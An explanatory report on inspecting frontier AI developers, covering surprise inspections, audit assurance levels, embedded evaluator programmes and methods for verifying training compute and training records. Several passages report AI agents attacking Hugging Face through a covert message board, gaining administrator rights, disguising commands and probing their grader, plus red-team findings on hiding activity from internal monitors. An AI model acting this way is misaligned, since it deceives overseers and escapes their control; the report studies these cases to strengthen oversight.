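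The monthly lottery draws are independent, so a visit in January doesn't make one in February less likely. If the regulator had promised exactly two surprise visits a year, Developer A would know after the second that no more were coming that year. Under the lottery, Developer A has an 89% chance of at least one visit during the year. In a year with more visits than average, the regulator takes the extra weeks from its reserve.

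The lottery is too weak to deter every breach. If Developer B switched off its internal monitoring for one month, it would face only a 17% chance of a surprise visit that month, well below the 30% in the worked example. Over three months the chance rises to 42%, but inspectors could still miss the breach. The yearly inspection therefore has to look for traces of short lapses, such as gaps in the monitoring logs.

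An emergency at one company could use up the whole reserve by June. If that happens, the regulator should shorten the yearly inspections and leave the lottery unchanged, because developers will stop believing the published odds once the regulator has lowered them to save money.

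## Examining a developer from the inside

Inspectors at a company have to reconstruct what happened from files and people's memories. Developer A, an invented company, has a framework that promises to test "the version we plan to release". By late April 2027, an outside evaluator, a customer and a cloud provider have each noticed something suggesting that the model it released on 20 April isn't the one it tested. In this example, the state's regulator can demand records and enter the premises. An auditor hired by the company could follow the same steps as the regulator, but would need the company's cooperation for most of them.

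### Setting the scope and saving the records

The inspectors first write down that they need to find out whether Developer A tested the version it released and whether the result allowed the release. They then record the period they will cover and what they need access to, which in this case is the model files, the training and test records, the approval system, messages about the release, and the people involved.

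An investigation with a narrow scope can miss the cause of a problem. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents to find such causes.

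Inspectors can't foresee everything they will need, so the agreement should cover later requests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose a sensible default in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Evaluators get whatever else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them.

The order to preserve records should go out before the first meeting, because a 30-day deletion rule would erase the 5 April test log on 5 May. It should also cover every checkpoint since March, staff messages, and the history of changes to the approval system. The inspectors then copy the decisive files and compute their fingerprints so that they can detect any later change.

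AI agents, as well as people, might alter records. OpenAI's agents had used part of a software storage system as a message board. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running that system. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. A developer should therefore keep a copy of important logs where its own AI agents can't reach them.

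### Following one release through the company

The inspectors start with the file that customers received and trace it back to the test. Developer A's records, which are invented like the company, show this:

| April 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–7 | Testers run the biological test on a checkpoint and log its fingerprint |
| 7 | The head of safety approves the release, citing the test |
| 8–14 | Engineers continue training from the tested checkpoint |
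| 15 | They save the result as a new file |
| 20 | The publication software accepts the new file, and customers get access |

A regulator can establish from the records that Developer A released a version it hadn't tested, but not why the approval of 7 April still counted on 20 April or whether the same thing could happen again.

To find out, the inspectors test the publication software with two harmless dummy models. The software blocks the first, which has no approval. It lets the second through, even though the inspectors changed the file after it was approved. The software checks that an approval exists but not that it belongs to the file. This is what its designers intended, and an inspector who tried only the unapproved dummy would have reported that the control worked. Other releases went through the same software, so the inspectors should check those too.

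They also interview staff one at a time, without managers present and before showing anyone the records, so that people don't adjust their accounts to match. It helps to begin with junior engineers. Suppose the training lead says she told the head of safety on 12 April that the extra training was improving the model's laboratory planning, but he says he thought it only changed the model's tone.

The inspectors then compare both accounts with the message log, which contains a message from her on 12 April that mentions laboratory planning. The message supports her account but doesn't prove that he read it, so the inspectors shouldn't report that he knew.

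Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it ran, although every case they found was small and easy to spot. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that many transcripts were missing small parts.

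Developer A's inspectors could do something similar by picking 100 training jobs from the cloud provider's records and looking for each in the company's own records. If they find all 100, they can be about 95% confident that the company's records omit no more than 3% of the jobs. They should separately look for any large job run shortly before a release.

### Corrections and the report

Before publishing, the inspectors send Developer A a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. If Developer A offers evidence that the extra training ended on 13 April, the inspectors check it and correct the date if the evidence supports the change. If the company asks them to remove the finding about the publication software because the fault is "immaterial", they should keep the finding and print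 the objection beside it. A list of all requested changes lets a regulator or second auditor see how much influence the company had.

That influence can be hard to see from outside. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues changed their draft's structure, emphasis and tone, as well as facts, after OpenAI commented on it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might get a shortened version, while the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full text.

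An Illinois audit report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material deviations, and whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks. If this duty applied to Developer A, its auditor would have to decide whether a week of untested training was a material deviation. The fault in the publication software would belong in the report either way, because it concerns an internal control.

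### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both write "we found no material deviations" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that readers could use to judge how much to trust such a statement.

| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
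| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Also how the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems and company processes | More confident findings about the whole company, though major deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the least trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any materially significant way | No |

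Roughly speaking, an AAL-1 auditor of Developer A might confirm that the test took place and the score was within the limit. An AAL-2 auditor who also saw the training records would probably discover the extra week. Neither could rule out that several employees had worked together to forge the test log, the training records and the approval.

A regulator should therefore treat a clean AAL-1 report as evidence that the company's account is consistent, and still check the decisive records itself. The levels would also help in Illinois, where two companies could publish equally favourable audit reports after giving their auditors very different access.

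### Three embedded assessments in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late to catch dangers from a developer's internal use of its models, and misses risks that depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all of its AI agents. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

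Evaluators carried out three such assessments in 2026. The table draws on accounts from METR (2026), Rein and Kaufman (2026), *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, and Wijk and colleagues.

| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March | 21 July to 11 August | 29 July to 16 August |
| Staff | One from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
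| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Main question | Can AI agents get around the monitoring? | How much does the system monitor, and can agents disable it? | What did the agents do, and why? |
| Access | Relevant internal systems; staff who answered questions | Code, monitoring settings and documents; about a dozen interviews | About 1,300 agent transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files; nine researchers |
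| Output | 26-page internal report; more detailed findings published in May | 61-page internal report; public summary | Public report with redactions |

At Anthropic, METR's David Rein acted as an attacker to test part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. He found several new weaknesses, including ways to hide activity from the monitors and mislead them. Anthropic fixed one flaw within a day. Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic ones remained. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it could easily miss any single attack.

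METR nevertheless concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. One reason was that the models of the time had too little knowledge of the monitoring to exploit it. Rein gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked them which were good. The best model got 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher who judged 12 of the ideas got around 90% right.

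Rein wrote that much of his confidence depended on the agents' ignorance, and that agents trained on all the relevant code could probably get away with serious attacks if they were misaligned. One person did the whole exercise, and it covered only some of Anthropic's systems.

A similar exercise at OpenAI found that the monitoring system could check an estimated 75% to 94% of the traffic from in-house agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The other 6% to 25% would have gone unchecked however well the monitor worked. The evaluators also found ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring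 system in pilot review*. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't tell how serious the omissions are.

The third assessment found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the software that graded their test worked.

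OpenAI's method of selecting transcripts strongly affected what the investigators saw. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search favours agents that took part in the attack and can miss those that only exchanged messages. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anything. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. An examiner should therefore ask how the company selected the files, and preferably write the search herself.

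The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and they couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they used AI agents to analyse it, spending roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, and one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

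### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised since

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

The team consists of six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted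 content.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

METR had much weaker terms in an earlier job for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust METR's statement that the company hadn't changed the conclusions.

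OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", meaning that they haven't covertly worked against the company. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be left out, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

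What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish, because Apollo first needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo could probably never publish an employee's account of an undocumented conversation.

thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance. The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without the company first choosing the colleague. Even so, the agreements could produce useful evidence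 about the systems they cover.

### Objections to letting outsiders in

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a rival. Anthropic has gone further by separating the METR team embedded there from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

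These measures seem adequate for fingerprints and approval records, but finding out why a model deceives people might require training details that the company considers secret, so some disputes are unavoidable. Supervision also has drawbacks. OpenAI had someone accompany the evaluators who tested its monitoring. An escort is reasonable in a room full of sensitive equipment but shouldn't sit in on staff interviews.

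Outsiders can also create a security risk, since an attacker might steal their passwords or files. METR's *Updates* disclosed two incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send secret files to evaluators, but a weaker reason to stop them from working on site. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building.

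The legal risk is harder to reduce. If an evaluator finds that Developer A released an untested model, the report could help the state prove a violation. Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing in advance how to handle publication, redactions and legal demands for documents. That would spare companies some surprises, but no procedure should protect them from the consequences of a breach. In a voluntary programme, a company may respond by keeping evaluators away from anything that might reveal one.

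Assessments also take up employees' time. A dozen one-hour interviews are a small burden, but a permanent team with constant questions could slow other work. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate the review. The coordinator can save everyone time by finding documents, but should not decide which ones the evaluators see.

The most worrying objection is that evaluators may grow too close to the developers they examine. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their account shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even when, like METR, it takes no payment.

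Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and state whether redactions affect the conclusions. They also recommend a continuous presence, which would help evaluators notice changes but also bring them closer to the staff. Replacing some of the team each year and having colleagues who have never worked at the company review its files could reduce that risk.

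### The company's own auditors

A developer's internal auditors, if it has any, know where the records are and can follow a problem throughout the year. An outside examiner should ask early for their past reports and a list of problems that management hasn't fixed. If a problem has been on that list for a year, the developer will find it harder to call it an oversight.

The examiner has to find out who sets the internal audit team's scope and who receives its reports. Auditors who report to the head of safety can't easily investigate the head of safety's approvals. Reporting directly to the board makes them more independent, although the company still pays their salaries.

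Financial auditors can use the work of a company's internal audit team if they first judge the team's competence and objectivity, and they repeat some of its tests. But repeating a test doesn't reveal what the test left out. Suppose Developer A's internal team tried to publish an unapproved dummy model in January 2027 and reported that the software blocked the attempt. An outside auditor who repeated the test would get the same result and miss the fault that mattered in April. If the auditor cited the internal report without repeating the test, a regulator who read both reports would have only one piece of evidence.

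### An invitation and a legal right

A company that invites evaluators can choose them, limit their questions and decline to invite them back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there, as do nuclear inspectors. US rules require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to what regular employees have, which is close to what Amodei and Altman promised voluntarily.

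The difference would matter if Developer A refused to hand over the training lead's messages. An embedded evaluator could at most report the refusal, if the contract allowed it. A regulator with a right to the records could order the developer to produce them and seek a penalty if it didn't. The Illinois audit falls between these two arrangements because the law requires an audit but the developer picks the auditor.

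An embedded evaluator who discovers a breach may also have no duty to tell the authorities. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go to a senior employee and then to the board or another oversight body. As embedded assessments mature, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if nobody else had dealt with them. This sequence gives the company a chance to fix problems quickly, but a regulator might learn of a breach months after the evaluator did.

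Invited evaluators can sometimes start sooner than a regulator could. METR and Redwood were at OpenAI nine days after the company concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and few state agencies could assemble such a team in that time. A regulator with the power to demand records could then require the developer to hand over the evaluators' unredacted report. But if it did so routinely, developers might invite fewer evaluators or ask them to put less in writing. The regulator should reserve such demands for suspected breaches and say so publicly in advance.

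## Checking how a model was trained

A regulator needs to know how many operations it took to train a model before deciding which duties apply. No instrument counts them all, so someone has to estimate the number.

### Two ways to count operations

Suppose the invented Developer A trains a new model in the summer of 2027, using 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Developer A's engineers report that they reached 40% of the maximum. The hardware estimate is:

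20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The second estimate uses the size of the model and its training data. The model has 5 × 10¹¹ weights (500 billion), also called parameters, and trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. That gives:

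6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵

The results differ by about 4%, which is reassuring because they rest on different records. A supplier can confirm the number of chips, and an inspector can count the weights in the model file. If Developer A reported only half the tokens to make the run look smaller, the second estimate would fall to 3 × 10²⁵, and the chips would have to have run at only 19% of their maximum to match it. An inspector should then ask why the company ran such expensive chips so far below their capacity.

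The second formula needs care with some designs, such as "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. If each token passes through a tenth of them, a checker who counts them all will overestimate the total about tenfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating training compute for complex designs and the need for standard methods.

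Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let developers choose their method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For Developer A's model, that margin gives a range of 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶. The margin matters more near a threshold. A company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold.

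### What counts towards the total

In the autumn, Developer A adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. California counts later training too, so the total is either exactly 10²⁶ or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, depending on which estimate of the first run the checker uses. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive covers models that used "greater than" 10²⁶ operations, so it covers this model only on the higher estimate.

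Developer A is already a frontier developer because of its earlier models, but the answer determines whether it must publish a report on this model. SB 53 doesn't specify a method or a margin of error. A regulator would struggle to prove a violation from a 2% difference between two rounded estimates, so it would need the detailed logs of the training run.

The EU also counts later training, and its guidelines are more detailed than California's statute. Developers should generally include all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer uses another model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's attempts.

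SB 53's definition doesn't mention generating training data. A company that spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations generating private examples would have to count those operations in Europe but could argue that they don't count in California. A checker in New York or Illinois should apply the counting rule in that state's act.

The European guidelines contain one exclusion that a developer could exploit. When developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, they don't have to count the larger model's training toward the small model's total. The small model can therefore be more capable than its total suggests. If the larger model is above the threshold, a regulator can still ask about it, but first has to learn that it exists.

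Sometimes a different company does the later training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that did Developer A's autumn training would be well above this threshold.

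### What a computing supplier can confirm

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain that cloud companies already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. The companies can probably use this data to tell whether a job was training or inference (running a finished model to answer users), and how much computing it took. They would not need to read the customer's code or data.

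For Developer A, the supplier could confirm that 20,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours, and probably that the work looked like training. But without access to code and data, it couldn't tell which documents Developer A used or whether the company ran a particular safety test. The autumn training would look much the same in the supplier's records whether Developer A was teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests or to plan laboratory work. A large computing bill can show that a law applies, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

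Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues want the same record-keeping duties to apply in those cases, so that a developer can't avoid them by supplying its own computing power. Because these records wouldn't be independent, a regulator would need to compare them with the chip maker's sales records or count the chips on site. Inspectors could do both with existing technology, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

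### Checking claims about data and grading

Suppose Developer A's framework also includes two promises about training. First, Developer A will remove from its training data 3,000 papers on making pathogens spread more easily. Second, during reinforcement learning, where automated graders score the model's attempts at a task, it will give the graders the model's final answers but not the reasoning the model writes beforehand.

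The second promise matters because developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. If graders marked the model down for suspicious reasoning, it might learn to leave the suspicious part out and still act on it.

| Evidence | For the removed papers | For the graders | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, which hold a run's settings | Which data the run was set to load | Which text the graders were set to receive | Engineers may have changed the settings during the run |
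| Code history, a dated record of changes to the software | When the filter changed, and who changed it | The same for the grading software | Engineers can run code that they never saved there |
| Data fingerprints | Whether a removed paper matches a file the run loaded | Whether saved grader inputs are the original ones | Changing one character changes the fingerprint |
| Checkpoints | Whether the model can complete passages from the papers | A starting point for repeating part of the training | The model may have learned the passages elsewhere |
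| Staff accounts | Whether anyone made exceptions | Whether another team used different graders | People forget, or protect their colleagues |

To check the first promise, the inspectors should start from the files that the run loaded, because a folder labelled "training data" may be incomplete. They compare the fingerprints of those files with the fingerprints of the 3,000 papers. A paper with different spacing would have a different fingerprint, so they also search for long passages that appear in both sets. If neither check finds a match, the files probably did not contain the papers. The model could still have learned the same facts from a textbook or from examples that another model wrote.

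To check the second promise, the inspectors can put a nonsense phrase into the reasoning of a dummy attempt, send the attempt through the grading software, and look at what the grader receives. If the grader receives the phrase, the software is passing on the reasoning, which breaches the promise. If it doesn't, the inspectors use the code history to find out whether Developer A used the same software throughout the run.

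The wording of the promise also leaves gaps. A model can repeat its reasoning in its final answer, where the grader will see it. The promise covers only automated graders, so human graders might see the reasoning. Another team might read the reasoning when choosing examples for fine-tuning, which is a different stage of training. The inspectors should ask staff about each of these practices and report any they find separately from breaches of the promise.

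Nearly all of this evidence comes from Developer A, which could have prepared a tidy set of files after training. One way to test whether the files are genuine is to use them to repeat part of the training and check whether this produces the same weights.

### Repeating part of a training run

By 2021, computer scientists had a way to check how a model was trained, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a checker repeats some of the training steps. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, report that later researchers found ways to forge these records for less than the cost of honest training.

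In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs, proposing that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors could then check whether the developer's declared training accounted for the snapshot. The same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published a statistical test based on the fact that a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it. A checker can use the test to see whether the checkpoints match the claimed order of the data. However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the test often misses undeclared data that a developer adds.

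Newer methods usually involve four steps. For Developer A, they might work like this:

1. **Commit.** Developer A divides its 90-day run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes. For each segment, it saves the starting checkpoint, the data in the order the model saw it, and the final checkpoint. It then combines the fingerprints of all these files into one code and gives the code to the regulator. If it later changes any file, the code no longer matches.
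2. **Draw.** The regulator chooses segments at random after it has received the code. *OVIG* (2026) proposes calculating the choice from the developer's code and a public random number that appears only later, so that the developer can't predict which segments the regulator will check.
3. **Repeat.** Technicians working for the regulator load each starting checkpoint and train it on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings.
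4. **Compare.** The technicians measure how far their result is from the recorded final checkpoint, as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment.

Repeating a training segment can give slightly different weights even when the developer's records are honest, because chips that share a calculation may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The checker therefore needs to allow for small errors. Suppose the weights moved 10 units during a segment and the repeat ended 0.02 units from the recorded checkpoint. The error is 0.2% of the distance moved, which could easily come from rounding. If Developer A had skipped the segment and recorded the starting checkpoint as the final one, the error would be 100%.

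If a developer has invented 10% of the segments, a checker who draws 10 of them has about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and one who draws 29 has about a 95% chance. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach on small networks, ten draws found no fakes in between 31% and 49% of such runs, roughly in line with the predicted 35%.

Setting the tolerance was harder. The researchers repeated parts of their own honest training run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw. For one type of image network, rounding differences pushed the tolerance as high as 84%. One forged run passed even though the checker had selected a partly fake segment to check.

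In Developer A's run, each segment took 4,320 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, repeating 29 segments would cost about $376,000, compared with $130 million for the whole run. But suppose Developer A used the banned papers in only 20 of the 10,000 segments and left them out of its records. A draw of 29 segments would have less than a 6% chance of including any of the 20. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to repeat about 1,400 segments, which would cost about $18 million.

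Re-running therefore works well for exposing a largely invented training history but poorly for exposing a small change. If Developer A's data records are accurate, searching them for the papers takes far less work than re-running because the search covers every segment.

Nguyen and colleagues point out two ways to cheat a poorly designed check. If the regulator announces its choices during the run, the developer knows it can fake whatever follows the last one. The developer could also train one model honestly, submit its records, and release a different model. To prevent this second kind of cheating, the checker should confirm that each segment starts with the checkpoint that ended the previous one, and that the last checkpoint is the released file. This needs only fingerprints, and would also have revealed the extra week of training that Developer A gave its earlier model in April 2027.

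The regulator also needs a suitable place to run the repeat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would use a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order". They are discussing rival governments, and a state regulator dealing with one company should find it easier to agree on a place. The regulator could take control of 200 chips at Developer A's site and repeat the 29 segments in about 26 days. The weights would never leave the premises, but the regulator would have to make sure that nobody at Developer A could interfere with the chips.

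### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma's system checks training as it happens. At every update, the software stores a compressed summary of the weights before and after, along with fingerprints of the data. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without detection. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates.

If Developer A tampered with 300 updates, these repeats would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. With 10 tampered updates, the chance would be about 10%. In the experiments, the system detected nearly all data changes of the size that earlier research had found necessary to plant harmful behaviour in a model.

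The data fingerprints would be especially useful to Developer A's inspectors, who could use them to check whether a passage from one of the 3,000 papers was in the training data, even if the company had stored the paper in a different file. But the signing software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the software's behaviour or copy its code, but a company with enough skill and motivation might be able to.

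### Sealed hardware and mathematical proofs

One response is to run the checking software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that repeats blocks of training inside such hardware. Matching fingerprints show that nobody has altered the records, and results that agree within a tolerance show that the calculation was correct. A checker can spread the blocks over several machines to save time.

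Such hardware is fast, but the checker has to trust its manufacturer and the way the protection works, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a determined government. They suggest placing a separate tamper-resistant processor next to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave monitoring through such hardware their lowest rating for readiness.

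A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince a checker that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its weights or data. The 2025 paper *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies such proofs to fine-tuning. The proof should fail if the developer swaps in forbidden data, skips an update or changes the training settings.

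Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one update of a fairly small image network. At that speed, 100,000 updates would take almost three years to prove one after another, and a large language model would need far more work per update.

Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove only what a finished model scored on test data. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the data, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The score isn't evidence of how the developer trained the model, because a model trained on the banned papers could get the same score as one that wasn't.

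| Method | What a pass supports | Cost in tests | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | The recorded data and settings produced the recorded weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full training run, mostly for the checker's own comparison run | Tested on networks of up to about 500,000 weights | Small changes in segments that nobody repeats |
| Signing every update (Liu and Sharma) | The run used the recorded data | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Tested on language models of up to 2 billion weights | A forged signing program |
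| Repeating blocks in sealed hardware (*Trusting What You Cannot See*) | The same, with protection against interference during the check | More blocks need more machines or more time | Research system | Flaws in the hardware |
| Proving every update | The declared training method and data produced the model | About 15 minutes per update for a small image network | Impractical for large language models | Where the data came from |
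| Proving a finished model's score (Liang and colleagues) | The model got that score on the auditor's data | 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights | Tested on the main operations, at short text lengths | How the developer trained the model |

None of these tests used a model close to the size of Developer A's, which has 250 times as many weights as the largest one in Liu and Sharma's experiments. If their 19% overhead also applied at that size, Developer A's 90-day run would take 17 days longer. A developer is unlikely to accept such a delay unless the law requires it.

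For now, a regulator could reasonably ask Developer A to carry out the least burdensome parts of these methods, which are saving checkpoints, keeping fingerprints of its data and depositing a combined code. Developer A has to do this during training because nobody can create trustworthy records of a run after it has finished. The regulator can decide later whether a suspicion justifies repeating any of the training.

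### Computing that nobody declared

A developer could pass all these checks on one model and secretly train another. Inspectors can look for a hidden run by comparing the computing power a company has with what it has declared. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries. The company then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

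Suppose Developer A owns 25,000 chips. Over 90 days, they provide 54 million chip-hours, of which the declared run used 43.2 million. At 40% use, the remaining 10.8 million would be enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold. To rule out a second model above the threshold, Developer A would have to account for at least 3.9 million of those remaining chip-hours, for example by showing that they were used to answer customers' questions.

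An electrical sensor might help to check that explanation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model. Software then raised an alarm when the current differed from these recordings. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

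If 20,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 2,000 an hour. They could instead look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, so it can't show how well this would work.

The system also depends on recordings of normal work that contain no training. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one type of hidden training altogether. Testing the software with ordinary training didn't reveal the fault, because it could still detect ordinary training. Inspectors should therefore control what the chips run during the recordings.

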